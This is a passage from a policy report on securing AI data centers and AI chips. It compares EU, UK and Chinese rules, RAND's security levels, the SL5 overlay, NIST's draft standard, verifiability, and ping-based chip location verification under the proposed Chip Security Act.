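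Since 2021, China has also required makers to report vulnerabilities in their products to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Researchers may not pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. European and Chinese testing teams therefore could not legally pool their unpublished results unless the maker acted as intermediary.

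### One server at three grid operators

Suppose that in 2028 an American company sells the same AI server to electricity grid operators in the EU, the UK and China, who will use it to forecast demand and detect faults. The server contains the TPM from the earlier example, and US export rules allow its GPUs in all three markets. Assume the British bill has become law with the supplier powers in it.

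In the EU, the maker assesses the server, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. The grid operator must show that it considered the supplier and that an attacker who took over the server could not reach the systems that switch power lines. A 2024 EU regulation also sets security rules for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries.

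In the UK, the operator has similar duties under existing regulations. It will probably ask for the documents the maker already prepared for the EU. If the operator has doubts about the maker, it can refer the purchase to the government and wait for a decision.

In China, the operator applies for a security review and submits the contract containing the supplier's promises. The reviewers may request test reports or design information. China also excludes foreign AI chips from some data centers, which could stop the sale before the review.

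| Evidence | EU | UK | China | Could one version serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: secure design, signed updates, component list | Technical documentation and declaration | Whatever the operator's contract requires | Whatever the reviewers request | Mostly; China may require its own cryptographic algorithms |
| Maker: new vulnerabilities | Report within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting them | No general duty | Report within two days | Only the technical description |
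| Maker: reliability as a supplier | Possible high-risk designation | Possible order against the supplier | Promises on data, control and supply | No |
| Operator: safe installation and use | NIS2 measures and electricity rules | Regulator's assessment | Yearly tests and a dedicated security office | Only the maker's installation guide |
| Operator: serious incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | 24 and 72 hours | As little as one hour | Only the facts of the attack |

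The first row is the most promising for international coordination. It could include the firmware's reference values, the results of attack tests and the effort spent on them, and instructions for restoring a corrupted server. All three operators could use the same file, and each could compare the reference values with its own server's attestation. A Chinese operator might not trust the American maker's file, but it could have a Chinese laboratory repeat the tests.

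Suppose attackers exploit a flaw like the one in MegaRAC and cause serious incidents at all three operators. The maker sends three reports in the EU and one in China. The operators send three in the EU, two in the UK and at least one in China. That makes at least ten reports about the same flaw, and several are due in the first three days, when the engineers who understand it are trying to fix it. A shared format would save some of this work. The EU is considering a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under its own laws, but no similar plan covers all three jurisdictions.

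Governments also learn about a flaw from these reports before every owner has fixed it. Security researchers criticized the EU's 24-hour rule for this reason while legislators were still debating it, and the Chinese rule raises the same concern for makers who sell to Chinese operators. The maker in the example would have to describe its flaw to two rival governments within two days, and either could use the description to attack servers elsewhere.

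### Good practice, paperwork or a test of origin?

Supporters of binding rules expect them to improve products sold in other countries too, because building one secure version is often cheaper than also maintaining an insecure one. For example, when a California law against shared default passwords took effect in January 2020, the server maker Supermicro began giving each new management controller a unique password. Grid operators in Europe and Asia got these controllers too, without a law of their own.

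The EU's proposed certification reform is also meant to make the European framework a global reference, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Cybersecurity Act Proposal*. Other governments are passing related laws. Singapore's parliament approved one for major data centers in October 2026, and about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need licenses, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). These laws have similar aims, but their paperwork may not be compatible, so a company with data centers in Singapore, London and Frankfurt may have to explain the same controls to three regulators.

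Critics also point to the cost of replacing equipment. The heads of 17 European telecommunications companies warned that the EU's supplier rules could use up money they need for new networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The companies, which would pay for the replacement, and the Chinese state, which owns the newspaper, both have an interest in the outcome, but the cost is real. It might be lower for AI servers than for mobile networks, because owners replace servers every few years anyway.

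The objection about national origin is more fundamental. China's trade promotion agency argues that the EU proposal discriminates against foreign suppliers in 18 sectors and breaks World Trade Organization rules (Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026)). China's own review of purchases is open to much the same complaint because it lets officials reject a product over trade disputes between governments.

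Governments have a security reason to look at who made a server. Attestation cannot expose a dishonest maker, and a laboratory could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor, so ownership and legal control are among the few clues available. Such rules also don't always favor domestic industry. In June 2026 British MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy that would have supported domestic technology (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

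Bans based on a supplier's nationality are a problem for common standards because the supplier cannot avoid them by improving its product. A company that expects a ban whatever its test results has little reason to pay for tests or open its designs to foreign laboratories. Secret orders make this worse because the supplier may never learn which risk it would have to remove, and allied governments may not hear about a danger they share. Governments could limit the damage by publishing separate findings on each product's technical security and on its supplier. Other countries could then reuse the technical finding even if they disagreed about the supplier.

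## What would a security standard for AI data centers contain?

Laws in force or in preparation in the EU, the UK and China require data center operators to manage risks and report incidents, but leave most of the engineering to them. A security standard would set more specific requirements for the chips, firmware, networks and building, and state how strong an attacker they must withstand. AI data centers still had no established standard of their own in July 2026, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Several American groups are working on one, and they often describe their goals using a scale from the research organization RAND.

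### Five levels of attacker

RAND introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviews with 32 experts. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a system should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

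| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Widely available security tools | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Multifactor authentication; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; data centers guarded or locked at all times | 2 |
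| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A "standard" operation is one that a top state agency can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that such a state prioritizes.

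Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A criminal group can still steal a model from an operator that has excellent guards but has forgotten a copy of the weights on an office server.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL4 and SL5 are therefore untested expert judgments about what should work.

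Even so, the scale has become a common reference. *Safety Security Framework*, a template from the evaluation organization METR for AI developers' safety policies, sets SL3 as the minimum security goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national program to bring American AI systems to the highest level.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 data center today. That conclusion applies to special facilities that only run finished models, for uses such as national security and emergency response. Training is harder to protect because researchers keep changing the software and need access to the results.

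### Where existing standards fall short

Data centers already follow many security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines how widely used ones, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, apply to a data center that trains frontier models and has one owner and one user. It finds that many of their requirements remain useful, but that the standards were not written with AI training in mind.

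Security at ordinary data centers focuses on traffic entering or leaving, which a firewall can inspect. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the AI chips, often over links where operators have nowhere to install an inspection device. An intruder who gets past the firewall may therefore face few further checks.

The systems that manage the cluster are another weakness. Baseboard management controllers and firmware update systems can reach thousands of servers, so an attacker who takes over the management network can spread through the whole cluster. The think tank recommends giving this network the strictest protection in the data center.

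Training also creates checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model that let work resume after a failure. Operators need them because hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, and sometimes hourly. But checkpoints are also portable, so a thief could take one. Existing standards do not sufficiently cover how to control access to checkpoints or detect changes to them.

Operators also lack common terms for incidents such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. Without them, the incident reports that European and British laws require would be harder to compare. One operator might report a "data breach" and another an "integrity failure" after the same kind of attack on a checkpoint.

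The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends an overlay, which is a document that adapts an existing set of security requirements to a particular environment. Overlays usually start from SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls from which NIST has selected low, moderate and high baselines. The think tank suggests using the high baseline for AI training.

### NIST's draft

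In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson start from high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST had already divided these systems into four zones, for computing, data storage, user access and management. Guo and Tomlinson apply the same zones to AI data centers, look for differences between the two kinds of system, and work out which threats those differences create.

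The access zone would differ most from that of a scientific supercomputer, which mainly serves researchers with accounts. An AI data center may answer questions from the public and fetch data from outside while doing so. Attackers can send many harmless-looking questions and train a cheaper copy of the model on the answers. Hardware attestation would not reveal this, because every machine would be working as intended.

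The draft has 14 headings for threats and challenges. Those on hardware include supply chain tampering, altered firmware, attacks through management controllers, and data left in a GPU's memory that the next customer could read. Another is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed its factory tests sometimes calculates wrongly without reporting an error. Operators could easily confuse such a defect with sabotage.

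For hardware, Guo and Tomlinson recommend a root of trust and confidential computing. They also recommend zero trust, an approach in which every user, device and program must keep proving that it has permission. These recommendations are sensible but general, and they don't specify a test to pass or an attacker to defend against. The draft also describes confidential computing as a way to isolate data from the data center's operator. After the TEE.fail attack, that description needs an exception for operators who can open the server.

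The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST plans to address the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff in a related project. For the computing environment, NIST intends to build on its security overlay for high-performance computing, which starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls (NIST, 2026). That baseline may be adequate for a university supercomputer, but the gap analysis recommends a higher one for frontier training.

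Guo and Tomlinson invited comments until September 25, 2026. Two months earlier, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) workshop had brought together several parallel efforts. The program included RAND's new SL3 standard and a framework for an AI data center security standard from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, presented its own overlay.

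### Designing for the strongest attacker

The task force published the first version of its overlay in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, but the overlay also covers sabotage, the theft of research and attempts to make systems unavailable. "SL5" can therefore mean different things in the two documents.

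The overlay focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip features, so that by 2028 or 2029 an AI developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The June 2026 update of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls.

In the proposed design, the whole network has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller isolated areas, called weight enclaves, which hold the models and only the software they need. Researchers can run experimental code elsewhere on the network, but code must pass testing and receive a signature before it enters an enclave. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other defense would still need a very long time to steal a model.

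Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the operator wants their theft to take at least a year. The maximum rate is the size divided by the time:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 63,400 bytes per second

At about four bytes of text per token, the enclave could send out nearly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 317 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. This might suit an internal research group, but not a public chatbot with millions of users. A thief could also compress the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which would cut the time needed to steal them from a year to three months but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

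RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits for the same reason. Some considered them extremely useful and practical, while others expected them to be ineffective and to harm legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need.

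The limit also makes it difficult to train one model at several sites. Larger amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, whereas training across sites normally requires constant communication. Guo and Tomlinson treat such training as an existing practice that needs protection, and cite Microsoft's dedicated fiber-optic network between data centers. A standard for the highest level might have to prohibit training across sites.

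Current AI chips do not fully meet the overlay's requirements either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control its own isolation, so that taking over the host would not expose the weights. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, promising, so an American-led standard may borrow an idea developed for a Chinese company's hardware.

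The chip would also have to stop a compromised host from leaking secret data by running permitted operations, each of which might be harmless alone, in a particular order. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or the developer could merge the operations into larger blocks and check each block in advance. The second option would not require the chipmaker's help.

### Comparing the requirements

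The SL3 column below follows RAND's 2024 benchmark, which predates the SL3 standard presented at the workshop.

| Area | RAND's SL3 benchmark | SL5 overlay | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Security-minded purchasing | Isolation controlled by the AI chip; encrypted links between chips; protection against physical tampering | Root of trust and confidential computing |
| Firmware | Frequent checks against a known good configuration | Only firmware signed by the maker; attestation of startup; tests on a sample of chips before acceptance | Verification from a root of trust |
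| Networks | Zero trust; authentication of connected devices | No outside connections; limits on outgoing data; two encryption devices from different suppliers between sites | Zero trust; monitored gateways, with rate limits for some high-security centers |
| Physical access | Guards or locks; searches for intruders and unauthorized devices | Double-door entrances; at least two cleared people present at all times | Left to a related project |
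| Emanations | No specific measure | Shielded rooms and racks; filtered power | Not covered |

Electronics give off radio waves and other signals, called emanations, from which a spy may be able to reconstruct data. RAND requires protection from the simplest attacks of this kind starting at SL4. The SL5 overlay takes most of its building rules from US standards for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. These rules ban all wireless devices, and they ban windows except where safety codes require them.

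Some of the rules would be hard to follow in a large AI data center. Hardware fails so often that repair crews would need frequent access, and every technician without the highest clearance would need an escort. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

The remaining disagreement is over whether overlays are the right approach. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data center brings limited benefits. They propose a data center that resembles a factory, with fixed software, no network connection, few people and strict control over what enters. That design would suit a center that runs one finished model for a government much better than it would suit a research laboratory, so a standard may need separate requirements for training and for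 running models.

### A data center that outsiders can check

A data center could meet every requirement in the SL5 column without giving a foreign government any way to confirm it. Some researchers therefore want the standard to require verifiability too, so that outsiders can check claims about the data center without relying on the operator's word. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification-by-design", with continuous results that could build trust among users, operators and exporters. They do not specify what the results should contain.

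*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveys 84 standards and specifications and derives a more specific set of minimum requirements: remote attestation, protected input and output, and logs that reveal tampering. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the report in a mentoring program under Onni Aarne, whose argument for such standards appeared earlier.

Suppose an operator promises to run only an approved model. Attestation can show that the servers loaded that model. Protected input and output show that nobody tampered with the questions or answers in transit. An inspector who arrives in June can use the logs to check what the servers did in March.

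Repeating all of March's work would be far too expensive, so the inspector would repeat a random sample on trusted machines. Before learning which records the inspector will choose, the operator publishes a hash that covers all of them, which prevents later changes. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

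If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks give a 3% chance. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large secret training run but could easily miss a few forbidden queries. It also cannot find work that the operator never recorded.

Ruiloba Portilla found no standard for the sampling procedure or for the format of the operator's commitments. The standards he surveyed come from 19 organizations and mostly protect host processors and mobile devices. He concludes that verification must for now stop at the host processor, but this is too pessimistic because NVIDIA's GPUs can already attest.

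Verifiability can also conflict with isolation. Attestation requires an exchange with the verifier, but the SL5 network permits no outside connections. An inspector could carry the verifier's random number in and the signed report out on approved media, because both are tiny compared with a model's weights. This would allow occasional checks, but not the continuous results that Guo and Tomlinson have in mind.

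### How an American standard could spread abroad

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it often becomes binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the American law firm Wiley, points out that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53. So do cloud companies that want approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. If the final AI guidance also becomes binding through contracts, large American cloud companies would have a reason to use the same server designs abroad. Smaller competitors might struggle with the cost of complying. In a report on the government's role, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness.

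Foreign operators may prefer their own government's rules. At the NIST workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol spoke about adopting a framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for an AI supercomputer. A published comparison of the British and American requirements would let such operators reuse much of their compliance evidence without changing frameworks.

If the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the overlay, other countries would have a say in the text. The rule for encryption devices would be easy to convert because FIPS 140-3 already refers to ISO requirements. But the building rules depend on documents from US intelligence and defense bodies, and some of the stronger equipment the overlay mentions is available only to the US government and its contractors. An international version would have to describe the protection required and let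 each country choose how to provide it. Countries could share the standard and still insist on separate evaluations, as with cryptographic modules.

Export conditions could work faster, because a buyer who refuses them does not get the chips. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. Under it, companies seeking general permission to build large AI data centers abroad would have had to meet security requirements for their computer systems, buildings and staff, including the FedRAMP High baseline. RAND's benchmark requires the same baseline at SL4.

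The rule's unequal treatment of allies drew more criticism than its security requirements did. It gave 18 countries and territories largely unrestricted access, including only 10 of the 27 EU members. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to withdraw it.

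The US government then turned to individual agreements. That same month, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not specify those requirements, so other countries could not adopt them or judge whether they were fair.

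A July 2025 executive order created a program to export complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. Proposals must include measures to secure the models and systems. With a published data center standard, buyers would know in advance what such measures involve, and officials would find it harder to demand different things from different countries.

Gulf governments have accepted closer supervision in return for chips, but that supervision mainly protects American interests. Verifiability could make the exchange more equal. Ruiloba Portilla argues that it could let importers show that they are using American chips as declared, and let foreign customers check that an American cloud company keeps their data confidential. A Saudi ministry would then get evidence about its American supplier from much the same equipment that the US government uses to check the Saudi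 data center.

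## Should a standard make chips report where they are?

Location verification is any method of checking where an AI chip is. Members of Congress want to require it for exported American chips because smugglers keep getting restricted ones into China. Chinese officials have cited the idea as a reason to suspect that American chips contain backdoors. Countries will find it harder to agree on location verification than on secure boot, because secure boot protects whoever owns the machine, while a location report is mainly useful to the government that controls the export.

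### How many chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who has studied location verification. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advocating for the bill of that name, estimates that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024 alone.

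Nobody has counted the chips, so these figures depend heavily on assumptions. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. Together these give a minimum, and researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Suppose the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. If that is half of all smuggled chips, the total is 100,000, but if it is a tenth, the total is 500,000.

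The routes are better documented. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely pathways, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

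NVIDIA long disputed that its AI chips were being diverted. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips.

### Timing a signed reply

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a chip because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. The leading alternative, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, measures how quickly the chip answers a message.

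A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs it, as in attestation, and the server stops the clock when the reply arrives. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways. The chip's greatest possible distance *d* in kilometers, for a round trip of *t* milliseconds, is therefore:

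*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*

A reply after 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 km of the server.

Suppose an exporter sells a GPU to a data center halfway between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, which are roughly 300 km apart, and there is a landmark server in each city. Both servers receive the GPU's reply after 2 milliseconds, so the GPU must be within 200 km of each. Circles of that radius around the two servers overlap in a strip 100 km wide and about 265 km long, and the GPU must be inside it. With only one server, the area would be about seven times as large.

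Real networks are slower than this because cables don't run in straight lines, switches briefly delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. If both replies took 6 milliseconds, the overlap would be 900 km wide and almost 1,200 km long, and the GPU could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. It still could not be in mainland China, because a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

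The method is therefore good at showing that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a 1-millisecond reply to a server there rules China out, but a 2-millisecond reply does not. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That precision requires the whole exchange, including the signature, to take no more than 0.8 milliseconds, so almost every data center would need a server nearby.

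Cheating is difficult because an operator can add delay but cannot remove it. A slow reply only makes the chip look farther away, which AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats as a warning sign. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the messages to a GPU in Shenzhen, but forwarding takes time too. To avoid that delay, the computer would have to sign replies itself, which would require extracting the GPU's key. A smaller loophole is that radio waves in air travel about 50% faster than light in fiber, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100.

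### What pings, inspections and declarations can detect

Feldgoise and his colleagues judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
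| Ping | A connected chip is within a certain distance of a server | Silent if the chip is off or disconnected | Yes |
| Physical inspection | The declared chips are in the building that day | Chips can move between visits | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner still has the chip it sends in | The chip can move again afterward | No |
| Video inspection | Chips with the right labels are in front of a camera | The camera may be in another building | No |
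| Inventory software | The chips the owner's system lists | The owner controls the system | No |
| Satellite positioning or network mapping | An estimated position | Easy to fake | No |

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. At the prices implied by the 2024 smuggling estimate, $12.5 million would buy roughly 250 to 350 chips. Investigating the alerts would cost extra.

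Those investigations could be the hardest part. A smuggler who knows about the pings will keep the chips off the internet, so officials would mostly see chips that don't respond. Chips also go silent because they are broken, in storage or on an isolated network. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 1% were silent for innocent reasons, officials would have to separate those 10,000 cases from the smuggled chips. Pings also can't reveal that smugglers diverted chips before installation, at least until the buyer's declared start date has passed.

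An inspector can find out why a chip isn't responding to pings. But if inspectors visit once a year, the absence of a chip moved the day after a visit goes unnoticed for almost 12 months, whereas a missed daily ping would show within a day that the chip might have been moved. CSET therefore recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

Company declarations of where chips are cost almost nothing. A declaration has some value if it comes from an American cloud company that runs its own data center abroad, because that company can be prosecuted at home for lying, but very little if it comes from a shell company that plans to disappear.

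None of these methods shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass the ping test in either case. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* dealt with this separately in November 2026 by restricting chip exports to data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. Officials need customer records to enforce that rule, and a chip's location adds little to them.

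### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised bill requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical procedure, and the Commerce Department chooses which kinds count. The options include pings, on-site audits or inventories, and certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips. The bill therefore doesn't require every chip to answer pings, and an isolated data center like the one in the SL5 overlay could use audits instead.

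The committee gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill did. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and compares the deadlines.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
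| Officials finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Chips need the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if suitable | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal training, also noticed a weakness in the audits. The text calls them "periodic", so inspectors could announce them in advance, which would give an owner time to bring missing chips back or borrow replacements. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

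The clause that the bill's supporters cite as a ban on kill switches only stops the Commerce Department from using this act to demand one. Under the clause, nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only in certain places). A chipmaker could still build a kill switch, and Congress could require one in a later law.

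The bill is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text would newly require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote the same week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export laws in the text. As of December 9, neither chamber had held its final vote. The negotiators may have changed the committee's deadlines.

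### The argument in Washington

Supporters say that without location verification, the United States must either block sales to countries with a smuggling problem, which pushes those countries toward Chinese suppliers, or sell to them and accept that some chips will go to China. The November 2026 rule takes the stricter approach, requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. If honest buyers in Malaysia could prove that their chips were still there, the Commerce Department would have less reason to hold up their orders. In a letter, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested Malaysia as a place to test location verification and proposed faster customs clearance for chips that have it.

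Supporters also argue that location checks would reduce privacy only slightly. NVIDIA's customers already collect data on the temperature and power consumption of each GPU, and a ping reveals nothing about the model a chip is training. The chip companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Some supporters have a commercial interest, however. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) comes partly from an organization that sells location checks.

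The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In 2025, it and other industry groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress passed a law. The industry is right that nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries. But demonstrations on H100s have worked, and nobody could prove the system at global scale before deploying it. A trial in one country would answer most of the open questions.

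Security specialists have a stronger objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American hospitals and military bases use the same chips that companies export. A flaw in the location feature could reveal where those chips are or give attackers a way in. The center compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The following year, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism, and the device never caught on.

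The comparison to the Clipper chip fits some versions of the proposal much better than others. The Clipper chip let the government read messages, while a ping only gets the chip to sign a number. But the Senate's 2025 bill required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which does suggest a kill switch. The committee version also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Both sides tend to overlook the risk that this record would be very useful to a spy or saboteur, even if every chip on it were perfectly secure.

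NVIDIA's position is less clear than its trade group's. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the measures were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The admission may be less significant than it sounds, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 the company also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers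 and could show which country the chips are in. NVIDIA's objection therefore seems more commercial than technical. It fears that foreign customers will stop trusting chips that report to someone else.

### China and the H20

Those fears had some basis. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export rules. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had announced that the US government would let sales of the chip resume.

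The regulator offered two pieces of evidence. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that the technology for locating NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no suspicious code, network traffic or test results. The first point was true, but it concerned what some members of Congress wanted in future chips, not what the H20 contained. The second may have been about what engineers could build rather than what NVIDIA had built. Transformer cites an engineer at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, as saying that NVIDIA's processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Ordinary attestation requires the same key, so its presence is not evidence of a backdoor.

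NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. A few days later, in a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", it argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It distinguished such hardware from optional software that the user controls. That exception would cover location software that a customer chooses to run, but not software that a customer must run as a condition of export.

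Chinese customers could not check NVIDIA's denial for themselves because so much of the GPU's design is closed, and US actions made the denial harder to believe. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quoted a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. A tracker hidden in a shipment is different from a backdoor in a chip, and it can follow chips in transit, which a ping cannot. But a buyer who finds a tracker will be less inclined to believe that the chip itself has no backdoor.

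Foster's next proposal would give Beijing a better argument than it had in 2025. He plans to introduce a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify a chip's license before the chip could connect. Withholding a license could stop a chip from doing useful work, which would give the US government something close to a kill switch. Chinese officials would then be right to say that location reports were a first step toward remote control, even though a clause in the current bill rules out such a requirement.

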